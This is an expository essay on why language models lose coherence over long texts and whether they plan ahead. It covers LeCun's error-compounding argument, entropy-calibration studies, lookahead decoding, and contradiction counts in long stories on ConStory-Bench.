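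The remaining explanation is that an early choice left GPT-2 with no good continuation, like writing "an" in a line that has to end in "pear". Avoiding such a choice would require lookahead. None of the documented faults clearly needs this explanation. The closest is the announcement that the mystery was "finally solved". A writer with a solution in mind would have gone on to give it, and GPT-2 apparently had none. But good continuations were still available, since almost any solution would have fit. The story went wrong later, when GPT-2 wrote that the origins were still unclear. Even after "four-horned", GPT-2 could have kept the story consistent by remarking that the name "unicorn" was misleading.

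This count is limited evidence about GPT-2's ability to look ahead. News reports and loose fiction rarely lead to dead ends, so these samples hardly tested that ability. A story can also lack a plan without containing any wrong sentences, and See and colleagues listed planning, along with reasoning and knowledge, among the abilities their models needed. The causes of an error can also overlap. "Four-horned" might have been a low-probability choice that sampling happened to pick, in which case the model had used the earlier sentence and the sampling was at fault. Checking this would require the model's probabilities, which the printed text doesn't include.

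### Small models and simple stories

If GPT-2's faults came mostly from weak knowledge and poor use of earlier text, a model with less to learn might avoid them. Eldan and Li (2023) tested this idea in *TinyStories*. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two later OpenAI models, write a large collection of stories of a few paragraphs, using only words that a three- or four-year-old would know. To keep the stories varied, they included in each request a verb, a noun and an adjective drawn at random from about 1,500 basic words. They then trained small transformers on these stories alone.

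In one comparison, the models continued a story in which Tom gives Jane some soup and she makes a face. The largest GPT-2 wrote that the soup was "too old". Tom replied that her soup had to be "fresh like your daughter", Jane asked for more, and Tom sent her away because he liked his soup "old and fresh". A TinyStories model with 28 million parameters, less than a fiftieth the size of GPT-2, wrote that the soup was bitter. Tom apologised and found bread and cheese, which he pointed out were not bitter, and Jane was happy. None of this requires lookahead, because once the model has written "bitter", it only has to keep using the word.

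Other prompts show where very small models fail. In one, Alice and Jack meet a girl called Jane, who asks their names. A model with 33 million parameters and four layers produced a correct reply, "I'm Alice and this is Jack." A model with 2.5 million parameters had Alice call herself Daisy, and one with 21 million parameters but only one layer had Jack introduce himself as Jane. The largest GPT-2 produced "Jack and Kate".

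Eldan and Li suggest that the small models of the time wrote incoherent text partly because their training data was so broad. A model trained on the web has to store facts about many subjects and also learn how sentences fit together. The soup story supports this, but the comparison favours the TinyStories model because its training text consisted entirely of stories like the prompt. The TinyStories models also made mistakes. In another completion, a family caught in a thunderstorm hides under a big tree, and when the storm passes they are "safe and warm inside their ancient house". GPT-4, which Eldan and Li used as a grader, judged the continuation mostly consistent with its opening.

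Still, a network far smaller than GPT-2 can write several connected paragraphs if the language and the world it describes are simple enough. Coherence over a few paragraphs is therefore weak evidence of lookahead.

### Readers' ratings of GPT-3 stories

GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the largest GPT-2. Xie, Cohn and Lau (2023), in *The Next Chapter*, had people rate its stories from 1 to 5 for fluency, coherence, relatedness to the prompt, logic and interest. They used three kinds of text: five-sentence everyday stories, fiction from the same Reddit forum that See and colleagues used, and news. Two groups did the rating, paid workers recruited online and volunteers from a university. The average scores for coherence were:

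| | GPT-3, paid raters | Human authors, paid raters | GPT-3, volunteers | Human authors, volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-sentence stories | 4.43 | 4.58 | 4.73 | 4.38 |
| Reddit fiction | 4.67 | 4.22 | 4.65 | 4.07 |
| News | 4.52 | 4.10 | 4.33 | 4.00 |

Xie and colleagues also evaluated a system built on the smallest GPT-2, with extra training on commonsense facts. For the five-sentence stories, the paid raters gave it 3.90 for fluency, half a point below GPT-3, and 3.48 for coherence, nearly a full point below. The contrast between the two gaps was even greater in the volunteers' scores. So GPT-3 improved on the GPT-2 system more in how sentences fitted together than in the quality of individual sentences.

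The scores above the human level call for more caution. Xie and colleagues cut the human-written fiction to its first ten sentences, so many of those stories had no proper ending. They also checked ten GPT-3 news stories by hand and found that seven closely followed real events, down to names and prison sentences. This suggests that much of the stories' coherence came from reports in the training data. Castricato and colleagues also warn that some raters take "coherence" to mean grammar, while others take it to mean the logic of the plot.

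GPT-3's news stories were also short, averaging 147 words against 499 for the human ones, and instructions to write more had no effect. We can't tell from the ratings whether it would have kept its facts consistent over several pages.

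## How errors build up as a model reads its own text

A model can predict human text well and still produce text that gets worse as it goes on. Teacher forcing trains the model to continue only human text, which rarely contains the model's own kinds of mistakes and odd turns. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes how, after the first error, the model conditions every later token on a corrupted prefix. If the model continues that prefix badly, the text becomes even odder.

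The buildup of errors could explain why GPT-2's long texts became incoherent, and this explanation doesn't depend on lookahead. If so, later models might write better simply because their errors build up more slowly.

### LeCun's argument

The best-known version of the argument comes from Yann LeCun, at the time Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a lecture at Harvard, supposes that each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. A text of n tokens is then correct with probability

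P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

If each token independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 500-token text has a 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, chance of being entirely correct. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% raises that chance to 61%, but it falls back to 0.7% for a text of 5,000 tokens. A novel of 100,000 tokens would have an even chance of being correct only if the error rate were about 7 in a million.

LeCun concludes that such models are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". His redesigned system would look ahead explicitly, using a model of the world to predict the results of whole sequences of actions and choosing the sequence that best meets its objective. He repeated the claim in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

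Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions the three assumptions behind it: that e is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from an error. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) reports in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

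### Errors that cluster and errors that can be repaired

The error rate surely varies between tokens. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) separates a small number of key tokens from the rest and gives each group its own error rate. Suppose that 25 of the 500 tokens are key tokens with an error rate of 0.01, and that the others have an error rate of 0.0001. The whole text is then correct about 74% of the time. However, if the number of key tokens grows in proportion to the length of the text, the probability that the whole text is correct still falls exponentially, but more slowly.

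Errors aren't independent either. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) found that models predicted the last digit of an answer more accurately when the earlier digits were correct. So errors tend to cluster, which leaves more texts with no errors for the same average error rate. At 1% per token, a 500-token text contains five wrong tokens on average. If errors always came in runs of 50, about 90% of texts would have none, and the rest would have about 50 each.

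Dependence between errors can also speed up the decline. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple formula in which each earlier error makes later ones more likely, so that the failure rate at step t is q(1 + c)^(t−1). With q = 0.001 and c = 0.01, the rate nearly triples by step 100. The paper offers the formula as an intuition and doesn't fit it to data.

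The third assumption, that errors are permanent, matters most. In the LessWrong discussion *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, one commenter points out that a model reasoning in writing can reach a wrong answer and then correct it. Miranda suggests describing this with two states, on track and off track. If a text goes off track with probability 0.01 per token and returns with probability 0.1, it is on track about 91% of the time, however long it gets. Miranda proposes to test whether the two-state model fits real systems better than LeCun's formula, but reports no results.

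LeCun's formula gives the chance that a text never goes wrong, while the two-state model gives the chance that it is on track at a given point. For an essay, the second is usually closer to what readers care about, since a writer can correct a wrong date in the next sentence. But LeCun's assumption that errors are permanent holds when no later text can fix the mistake, such as when a model has written "an" and the next word has to be "pear".

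### The drift in 2019

Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) made the first careful attempt to measure whether errors build up, in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*. They measured entropy, which is a model's average uncertainty about the next token. A model that divides its probability evenly among 20 tokens has an entropy of ln 20, or about 3 nats, so the exponential of the entropy is an effective number of choices.

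If a model's probabilities were exactly right, its texts would be statistically the same as human ones. Its entropy rate, the entropy per token as it writes, would then equal its log loss on human text. Researchers call a model calibrated when these two quantities are equal.

Braverman and colleagues gave each model a passage of real text, let it continue by sampling from its full distribution, and recorded the entropy of its predictions at every position. They averaged the entropy over more than 500 continuations and used the average at the 700th token as the long-run rate. The table gives both quantities as effective numbers of choices. LSTMs are a kind of recurrent network.

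| Model | Training text | Log loss on human text | Entropy at token 700 | Rise in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWD-LSTM | Penn Treebank | 58.3 | 93.1 | 0.47 |
| CNN-LSTM | Google Billion Words | 29.8 | 49.4 | 0.51 |
| Transformer | Google Billion Words | 28.1 | 34.7 | 0.21 |
| GPT-2 | Web pages | 23.7 | 61.2 | 0.95 |

All four models became more uncertain as they wrote, GPT-2 most of all. But the models were trained on different texts, so the table doesn't reliably show which design becomes uncertain fastest. OpenAI hadn't released GPT-2's training data, so Braverman and colleagues used *New York Times* articles as the human text.

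Although a mismatch in entropy proves that a model's text differs from human text, the two can still differ when their entropy matches. Braverman and colleagues give the example of a model that draws each word according to its overall frequency, ignoring context. Its entropy stays constant as it writes, but its text is nonsense from the start.

### How a small loss allows a large drift

One might expect a model with a very low loss to be safe from drift. Braverman and colleagues prove that it needn't be. Let ε be the model's average excess loss per token, meaning the amount by which its loss exceeds the lowest possible. Over texts of T tokens with a vocabulary of M, the gap between its entropy rate and its log loss can be as large as about

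√(2ε(T + 1)) × (ln M + ln(1/ε)/T).

For ε = 0.001, T = 1,000 and M = 50,000, the bound is about 15 nats. The entropy of a distribution over 50,000 tokens can't exceed about 10.8 nats, so the bound adds no constraint at these values.

They also give an example in which the worst case happens. A model writes perfectly, except that at each token it has a probability of 1/T of switching permanently to random words. With T = 1,000, about 63% of its texts have turned to gibberish by the last token. Yet its loss on human text is almost perfect. It has a probability of about 0.37 of never switching, so it gives every human text at least 0.37 times the correct probability. This raises its loss by at most about 1 nat over the whole text, or 0.001 nats per token.

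This model fits LeCun's formula exactly, with e = 1/T and no recovery. Training would hardly penalise it, because during training the model always reads human text.

### Seventy billion parameters later

The 2019 results left open whether larger models would drift less. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, tested this in four families of open models (Qwen2.5, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia). Most of the models had between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters. Each model continued 5,000 passages of up to 1,024 tokens from each of three sources (Wikipedia, stories from Reddit and solutions to programming problems). Every passage began with 128 tokens of human text.

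The models' log loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly over a passage, while the entropy of their own text kept rising. On Wikipedia and the stories, entropy rose about as fast in large models as in small ones.

Cao and colleagues use an exponent, s, to describe how model size affects calibration error, the gap between entropy and log loss. Multiplying the number of parameters by 100 multiplies the error by 100ˢ. For the two text sources, the exponent averaged about −0.05, so a model 100 times larger had an error only about 21% smaller. The newer families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, did better on text, with exponents around −0.13, which would mean a 45% reduction. For code, the exponent averaged about −0.3, which would mean a 75% reduction.

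A toy model offers a possible reason why progress on text is so slow. It is trained on m tokens drawn independently from a power law, in which the i-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/iᵃ. It then generates text by drawing from the tokens in its training data. If it draws a token that appeared only once in training, it derails, meaning that its entropy rises by a fixed amount C and stays there. If the probability of derailing at each token is q, the average entropy after t tokens has risen by about qtC, as long as qt is small. For example, if q is 0.001 and C is 3 nats, the average rise at token 100 is 0.3 nats.

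More training data makes the once-seen tokens familiar, but also brings in new tokens that the model has seen only once. The probability of writing one of them therefore falls slowly, in proportion to

m^(1/a − 1).

For code, the measured a is about 1.5, which gives a predicted exponent of −0.33. For the Reddit stories, a is 1.114 and the predicted exponent is −0.10, so reducing the error tenfold would take 10¹⁰ times as much data. For Wikipedia, a is 0.918, and the formula predicts that the error grows slightly with more data, although strictly the formula applies only when a is above 1. The measured exponents are fairly close to these predictions, but with only three sources the agreement could be a coincidence. Cao and colleagues suspect that the newer families scale better because developers added a late stage of training on cleaner, less varied text, but they can't check this because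 the details of that training aren't public.

A rising average doesn't settle the argument about recovery, because a rise of 0.5 nats could mean either that every text gets a little vaguer or that one text in ten collapses and gains 5 nats. Excerpts from one of the Qwen2.5 models show how widely individual texts vary. At around 2.5 nats per token, most read like ordinary encyclopedia prose. At 5 nats, a recipe list turns into phrases such as "Polymorphous wonders of the Cross Shades". Below 1 nat, the model lists invented tropical storms or copies text from its training data.

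Low entropy doesn't guarantee consistency either. In another excerpt with entropy below 1 nat, the model describes a battleship's part in an incident in late 1940 as "following" the outbreak of the Second World War, which it dates to 1941. Entropy detects text that becomes incoherent, but it can miss contradictions that the model generates with high confidence.

### How truncation hides the drift

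Users rarely see this drift because they rarely sample from a model's full distribution. Truncation, which removes the least likely tokens, makes the model less likely to write a token that derails it. Leaving fewer tokens to choose from also directly lowers the entropy at every step, which offsets some of the rise. But truncation doesn't improve the model's predictions after a strange token.

Truncation also makes the text less varied. Cao and colleagues measure diversity by the log loss on human text, because a model can have a low loss only if it gives a fair probability to everything people write. Suppose a perfect model of the breakfast sentence gives banana 0.35, apple 0.30, pear 0.20 and orange 0.15. Its entropy and its loss are both 1.34 nats. At a temperature of 0.5, banana rises to 0.45 and orange falls to 0.08. The entropy drops to 1.21 nats, but the loss rises to 1.38. If the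 sampling rule keeps only the top three fruits, orange gets a probability of zero, and the loss on a sentence that contains it is infinite.

In the experiments, every reduction in temperature also lowered the entropy and raised the loss. Small and large models needed similar temperatures to bring the calibration error to zero. This fits the finding that small and large models drift at similar rates, and may explain why people use about as much truncation when sampling from large models as from small ones.

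Instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a base model into an assistant, had a similar effect. It lowered the entropy and raised the loss, and the largest tuned models had too little entropy rather than too much. Llama 3 was an exception because tuning seemed to increase its calibration error, but Cao and colleagues suspect a fault in the settings for splitting its text into tokens. So an assistant can write long, steady text even if its base model drifts, but its texts will resemble each other more than texts by different people do.

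### Calibrating by looking ahead

Braverman and colleagues showed that a model can in principle be calibrated without this drawback. Their first procedure raises the probability of every whole text to the same power, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. They choose the power that gives the lowest loss on human text and prove that the entropy rate then equals the log loss. But the rescaling requires a sum over all possible texts, which is infeasible.

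Braverman and colleagues' second procedure looks one token ahead. For each candidate token, it computes how uncertain the model would be about the token after it, and lowers the probability of candidates that lead to more uncertainty. On an LSTM, this reduced the effective number of choices late in the text by almost 20. They also tried it on a transformer. Without the correction, the transformer began a press release about Bluepoint Games in Vancouver and ended with a company called BlueMountain in Redwood City. The corrected texts were shorter and stayed on topic better, though the researchers had picked openings on which the uncorrected model rambled.

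Cao and colleagues extend the idea to the whole remaining text. Let p(y) be the model's probability for candidate y, and H(y) the total entropy of everything the model would write after y. The corrected probability is proportional to

exp[(1 + α) ln p(y) − αH(y)],

where α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose one candidate has a probability of 0.8 and two rarer ones have 0.1 each. One of the rare tokens is harmless, while the other would derail the text and add 20 nats to H. With α = 0.1, the harmless token drops only from 10% to 9.1%, but the derailing one drops to 1.2%. Truncation can't make this distinction, because it sees two tokens with the same probability.

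They prove that this correction removes nearly all the calibration error without raising the log loss, provided one can train a predictor of H(y) that is accurate on new text. The procedure calibrates the last token first, trains a predictor of the entropy at that point, uses it to calibrate the token before, and repeats these steps back to the first token. This requires a separate predictor for each combination of position and candidate token. For 1,000 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000, that is 50 million predictors, which is impractical. The proof therefore shows only that the trade-off between stability and diversity isn't inevitable in principle.

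A predictor of future entropy is a form of lookahead, because it estimates something about text the model hasn't written and the estimate affects the current token. Much like the soft value V in Blondel and colleagues' equation, it gives each candidate token one number that measures how well the text can continue from there. But it doesn't represent any particular later word, so a network that computed it internally would be looking ahead without doing latent planning. The correction is also unusual because it avoids a word that the model would continue badly, rather than choosing a word to fit one that is coming, as a person does when writing "an" before "apple".

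Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, made a practical version that looks about four tokens ahead and computes future entropy only for tokens that might be chosen. In their tests, its entropy closely matched the target, while the usual truncation rules missed it even after tuning. A language model judge compared stories from each method with stories from min-p, a truncation rule that drops tokens much less likely than the top one. The judge preferred Ahmed and Singh's method to min-p 58% of the time, top-k to min-p 54% of the time, and top-p to min-p 51% of the time. Stories from their method also overlapped less with one another than stories from any of these rules.

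On a sample of school mathematics problems, the lookahead method got 85.4% right and greedy choice got 79.3%. The reported scores are all consistent with a sample of only 82 problems, which would make the lead five problems. These results suggest that adding a few tokens of lookahead from outside the network helps, but they don't measure how much lookahead the network already does.

### How much of the improvement since GPT-2 this explains

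Cao and colleagues didn't test GPT-2, so comparing it with later models requires extrapolation. At the exponents they measured for text, the calibration error would be 18% to 39% lower in a model with 70 billion parameters than in the largest GPT-2. These exponents come from comparing models within a family, so they wouldn't reflect an improvement that lowered the error of a whole family at once. Still, they give little reason to think that later base models write better mainly because they accumulate errors more slowly.

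Truncation doesn't explain the difference either, since OpenAI already used it for the unicorn story. Instruction tuning is a better candidate, because GPT-2 had none and it can keep entropy low over a long text. But lower entropy suppresses drift by making the text less varied, and it doesn't help the model use facts from earlier pages.

GPT-2's "four-horned" unicorns appeared in a short, fluent passage, which a slower build-up of errors would have improved only slightly. This also suggests that most of the improvement since GPT-2 probably comes from better predictions at each step, including better use of the earlier text. The entropy measurements can't show whether lookahead contributes to those predictions.

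## Long stories by present-day models

In 2019, GPT-2 contradicted itself four times in a news story of fewer than 400 words. Present models can write 10,000 words in one response, and researchers have begun to count the contradictions in stories of that length. The best models make very few. Several changes since GPT-2 could explain the improvement: longer context windows, better use of earlier text, training that scores whole responses, and plans written out before the story. Most of these would reduce contradictions even without any lookahead inside the network.

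### Counting contradictions

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, built ConStory-Bench, a benchmark of 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. They took existing stories from seven public collections and had OpenAI's o4-mini rewrite them as four kinds of prompts. Generation prompts give a minimal setup, such as a dog with pancreatitis that has to give up table scraps. Continuation prompts give an opening, and expansion prompts give an outline of the plot. Completion prompts give the beginning and the ending, and the model fills in the middle.

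The checker also runs on o4-mini. It scans each story for passages that might conflict, using separate instructions for five categories of error: timeline and plot, characters, world and setting, factual details, and narrative style. It then compares the passages in pairs and labels each pair consistent or contradictory. For every contradiction, it has to quote both passages, give their positions and explain the conflict, so a person can check the label.

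In one story, Dorian has "blue eyes blazing with barely restrained fury" in paragraph 6, but he and his twin have "matching emerald eyes" in paragraph 17. In another, a box of books is labeled "Donations - 1983", but twelve paragraphs later a character recalls that her grandmother donated them when she was in middle school, in the late 1970s.

The main score is the number of errors per 10,000 words. Some of the results were:

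| Model | Average words per story | Errors per story | Errors per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6,237 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3,724 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.71 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 1,442 | 0.38 | 3.45 |

The last column averages the rates of individual stories, so it isn't exactly the ratio of the two columns before it. GPT-4o made as few errors per story as GPT-5, but given the same length instructions, it wrote stories only about a seventh as long.

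GPT-5's rate is about one error per 88,000 words, the length of a novel. GPT-2's unicorn story had about one per 100 words. That story is a poor baseline because it is a single short sample read by hand, but the gap is so large that differences in checking can hardly explain it. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025, and neither is its developer's newest model.

### How far to trust the checker

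To test the checker, Li, Guo and colleagues had a model write 200 stories with 1,000 planted errors. The checker found 550 of them, and 88% of the passages it flagged were planted errors. If real contradictions are as easy to find as planted ones, the true contradiction rates are about 1.6 times the reported ones. Two professional web novelists found fewer than one in five of the planted errors, but they read all 200 stories in two days and were paid a dollar a story, so they can't have read very carefully.

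A smaller comparison suggests the opposite, that the checker overcounts errors. In *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), people read 36 stories that the checker had also assessed. The checker flagged eight errors, counting each type once per story. The readers confirmed four of these and found one that it had missed, so it reported 1.6 times as many errors as they did. The sample is tiny, and the novelists' results show how easily people overlook contradictions, so neither correction is very reliable.

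Some of the examples from Li, Guo and colleagues are also doubtful. One narrator has been hitchhiking since he was 21, "a full decade before the millennium turned", and later says he has been doing it for "about six years". The checker flags this as a contradiction, but both statements are true if the conversation takes place in 1996. The researchers also acknowledge that the checker can't distinguish a mistake from a deliberate surprise. The ranking includes no human-written stories, so it doesn't show how often novelists contradict themselves.

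### Which facts go wrong, and where

Most of the errors concern factual details or time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 makes 0.52 errors per 10,000 words, of which 0.22 concern factual details such as names, appearances and quantities, and 0.13 concern timeline and plot. The error about Dorian's eyes is typical, because the model could have avoided it by repeating the colour it had already written.

Two of the benchmark's 19 error types are more relevant to lookahead. "Causeless effects" are outcomes, skills or objects that appear without preparation, and "abandoned plot elements" are mysteries or promises that the story never returns to. A writer who knows that a key will open the safe in chapter 9 can mention the key in chapter 2. But the model rankings combine these errors with wrong dates and durations, so a good score is mainly evidence of good memory.

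Li, Guo and colleagues also recorded where seven of the types occur. For six of them, the original fact appears on average 20% to 24% of the way into the story, depending on the type, and the contradiction 34% to 49%. The seventh, a muddled point of view, usually contradicts something nearby. The researchers conclude that contradictions cluster between 40% and 60%, but four of the six averages are below 40%. An average also can't show a cluster, since contradictions spread evenly over a story would average 50%.

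*When Stories Evolve* (2026) looked at when contradictions appear in simulated worlds, where some agents play the characters and another narrates. Of the contradictions in 20-step runs, 37% came after step 10 in one group of models and 56% did in a group of frontier models. An even spread would give 50%, so contradictions don't seem to pile up steeply towards the end, as they would if each one made the next much more likely.

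Li, Guo and colleagues found that entropy was higher in contradictory passages than in whole stories for two small Qwen3 models, by 12% for one and 19% for the other. They infer that the models in effect "do not err unknowingly", since they go wrong where they are less certain, and suggest using high entropy as a warning signal. But passages that state a name, a date or an eye colour may be less predictable than ordinary narration even when they are correct, so a fair comparison would use correct statements of the same kind.

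### Longer stories with fewer errors per word

One might expect the error rate to rise with length, because a new statement can contradict any earlier one. A story four times as long has about four times as many statements and sixteen times as many pairs of them. If every pair had the same chance of conflicting, the errors per 10,000 words would quadruple.

In *ConWriter*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 20 of the ConStory-Bench prompts, requiring stories of at least 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000 words. The table gives the results for the 3,000-word and 12,000-word minimums when the models wrote without any extra system. The error counts were calculated from the published rates and word counts.

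| Model | Errors per 10,000 words, 3,000-word setting | Same, 12,000-word setting | Errors in 20 stories, 3,000-word setting | Same, 12,000-word setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4-Fast | 1.39 | 0.41 | 9 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.07 | 0.66 | 10 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.97 | 0.37 | 6 | 9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 0.25 | 3 | 6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.47 | 0.37 | 3 | 9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.32 | 0.12 | 2 | 3 |
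| GPT-5 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 2 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.17 | 0.33 | 1 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0 | 2 |

The error rate was lower in the longer stories for seven of the nine models, but the number of errors rose for all nine. GPT-5's rate fell by about a third, yet its 20 long stories contained five contradictions, compared with two in its 20 short ones. A reader who wanted a story without contradictions would have done better with the short ones.

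The samples are also small. One error more or less in GPT-5's 20 short stories would change the error rate by about 0.15, which is more than the drop between the two lengths. A model that has to fill 12,000 words may also add description that states few checkable facts, which would lower the error rate even if the model's memory were no better.

Judge models become unreliable at checking longer stories. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) reports that when a judge reads whole stories of 50,000 or 100,000 words, the number of contradictions it finds grows far more slowly than the length. The longest stories therefore look the most consistent when measured by contradictions per word. To correct for this, the paper has the judge look for errors only in roughly the last 10,000 words, while still checking them against everything earlier.

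### A novel from a one-paragraph prompt

The journalist David Corn described a longer attempt in *Mother Jones* in August 2026. He gave Anthropic's Claude a paragraph about a writer with five rejected novels who secretly writes another with a chatbot. The book becomes a bestseller, the secret gets out, and the writer's account of what happened also becomes a bestseller.

Claude first produced 6,000 words in fifteen chapters. When Corn objected that this was too short for a novel, Claude offered to expand it and wrote about 48,000 words in 41 chapters. The hero, Ethan Moss, has an ex-wife, a nine-year-old daughter, a successful friend and a cat called Bellow. The novel includes titles and plots for his five rejected books, the number the prompt required.

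Corn decided that the novel "isn't so bad". According to an Italian summary, Libero's *IA rimpiazzerà gli scrittori?*, he found the plot tense but fairly predictable, and admired a scene in which Ethan confesses to a journalist. He complained that the book read like a draft, with hurried action, thin secondary characters and far too many similes. He also found the chapters, which average under 1,200 words, too short.

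None of these complaints is about a contradiction, but the book may still contain some, because Corn was reading as a critic and not checking details such as eye colour for consistency. At Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate on ConStory-Bench, a book of this length would contain two or three errors that the checker would flag, though Libero notes that nobody knows which Claude model he used.

The novel is poor evidence of lookahead in any case, because Corn supplied the whole plot, including the ending. The 6,000-word version was also already in the conversation when Claude wrote the long one, so Claude could presumably use it as a detailed outline.

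### Longer windows and better use of earlier text

Longer context windows must account for part of the improvement. In the ConStory-Bench stories, the average distance between a fact and its contradiction was 23% to 31% of the story's length for most types of error, or 2,100 to 2,800 words in a 9,000-word story. GPT-2's window held about 750 words, so at that distance the fact would often have dropped out of it. The leading present models have windows of more than 100,000 tokens, which easily hold a 10,000-word story.

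The size of the context window can't explain the errors that remain, or why some models make thirty times as many as others. LongAlign-13B, which its developers trained to read 64,000 tokens, had the highest error rate in the benchmark, 3.66 per 10,000 words, even though its stories averaged only 1,624 words and clearly fit in its window. It is a small and fairly old model, so it may have done badly for many reasons.

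Such models must differ in how well they use the text in front of them, or in how well they choose what to write. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* offers a little evidence that the earlier text is enough for a good model. The paper compares NarraWorld, a system that keeps an organised record of the story's world, with giving the model everything written so far. Readers found one error in twelve stories with each method, and three with Graphiti, another memory system. These counts are so small that the three methods may be equally good.

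### Training on whole responses

GPT-2 was trained only with teacher forcing. Developers now add a stage in which the model writes complete responses and receives a score for each. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a second model learns to predict their preferences and provides the scores. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in high-scoring responses and lowers the probability of those in low-scoring ones.

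Scoring the long responses a model writes itself can penalise faults that teacher forcing barely penalises. Braverman and colleagues' model can switch permanently to random words at any token, yet it predicts human text almost as well as it would without this fault. When it writes long responses itself, many of them end in gibberish and score very badly.

It can also penalise dead ends. Suppose a model has to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "chair". Couplets in which it wrote "ate an" score 0.2 on average, because the rhyme usually fails, and those with "ate a" score 0.8. Training will make "an" less likely here, although the word was fine when the model wrote it. In effect, the model learns how each token tends to turn out. It may do so by representing "pear" in advance or by learning which articles work well after which rhymes, and the score rewards both equally.

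There is less direct evidence that this training makes stories more consistent. LongWriter-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write very long texts, averaged 13,393 words on ConStory-Bench, more than any other system. It made 0.67 errors per 10,000 words. Qwen3-32B had a lower error rate, 0.54, but wrote less than half as much. The benchmark doesn't include LongWriter-Zero's starting model, so we can't tell how much of its consistency came from that training.

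### Plans the model can read

A model that has written an outline can prepare for later events by referring back to it instead of looking ahead. Suppose the model notes in its outline for a detective story that the butler is the murderer and only pretends to sail to Lisbon. When it writes the harbour scene in chapter 2, it can use that note to make sure nobody sees him board, so that the scene fits an ending it hasn't written yet.

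The model still needs some foresight to write a good outline, but an outline is short, and the model can correct it before the story begins. If it detects while outlining chapter 9 that the butler couldn't have been in the house, it can add a note that the ship should leave a day later. If it detected the same problem while writing chapter 9 of the story itself, it would be too late to change the earlier chapters.

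Reasoning models write notes of some kind before they answer, often out of the reader's sight. The benchmark includes four pairs of closely related models with and without this step. The figures are errors per 10,000 words:

| Pair | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 1.60 | 0.96 |
| Ling-1T and Ring-1T | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 2.42 | 3.42 |

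The reasoning model did better in three out of four pairs. This fits the idea that written plans help, but the scores don't show whether the reasoning contained a plan. Reasoning models have also had more training on whole responses, so we can't tell from these pairs whether planning or the extra training explains the better scores.

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-4.6, a Chinese open model, having some text to build on seems to matter more than knowing how the story ends. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made fewer errors on expansion and completion prompts (0.50 and 0.40), which supply an ending, than on generation prompts (0.67). But it made slightly fewer still on continuation prompts (0.39), which give only an opening. GLM-4.6 showed the same pattern.

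Outlines can even increase errors. Li, Yang and colleagues tested DOME, a system that has a model write from a continually updated outline, with three models at three lengths. DOME lowered the error rate in five of the nine comparisons and raised it in four. With Qwen3.5-Plus at 3,000 words, the rate rose from 0.17 to 0.85. The researchers suggest that a loose outline hinders a model that could have kept track of the story without it.

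Their own system, ConWriter, writes one scene at a time and keeps two records, one of things that must not change, such as the rules of the world, and one of the current state of the characters and events. Before each scene, it lists what must already be true, what the scene has to change and what it must not change. It then checks the draft against the list and has the model rewrite only the sentences that conflict with it. ConWriter lowered the error rate in eight of the nine comparisons, and in the ninth the rate was already zero.

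ConWriter looks for the same kinds of error as the benchmark's checker, which may inflate its results. In one test with GPT-5.4-nano, it used about 13 times as many tokens as direct writing. It also failed with GPT-5 on stories of 6,000 words or more, because the model either didn't fix the errors or shortened the story while fixing them. But where ConWriter works, the same network produces more consistent stories, so the gain must come from written records and checks rather than from a greater ability to look ahead.

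### Do tuned models follow a hidden blueprint?

A model might also have a plan that it never writes down. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Predicting vs. Acting* that RLHF gives models something like this, an "implicit blueprint" for the whole response. They compared base models with RLHF versions, mainly from Meta's Llama 2 family, by sampling 100 responses to each of 80 short questions. They used stricter truncation for the base models so that both sets of responses would be about equally varied overall.

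The tuned models' responses were much more alike in structure. On average, the most common ten-word sequence appeared in 60% of the responses to a question. The researchers aligned the 100 responses with a program that biologists use to compare genetic sequences, and looked for "anchor spans", passages of at least 30 characters that at least 20 responses shared at the same place. Asked about the differences between Python and JavaScript, a tuned model produced several long anchor spans in the same order in nearly every response, with varied text in between. The base model's responses to such questions had no common structure. The tuned models' responses were most alike at the beginning and the end, so they tended to diverge in the middle and then converge again.

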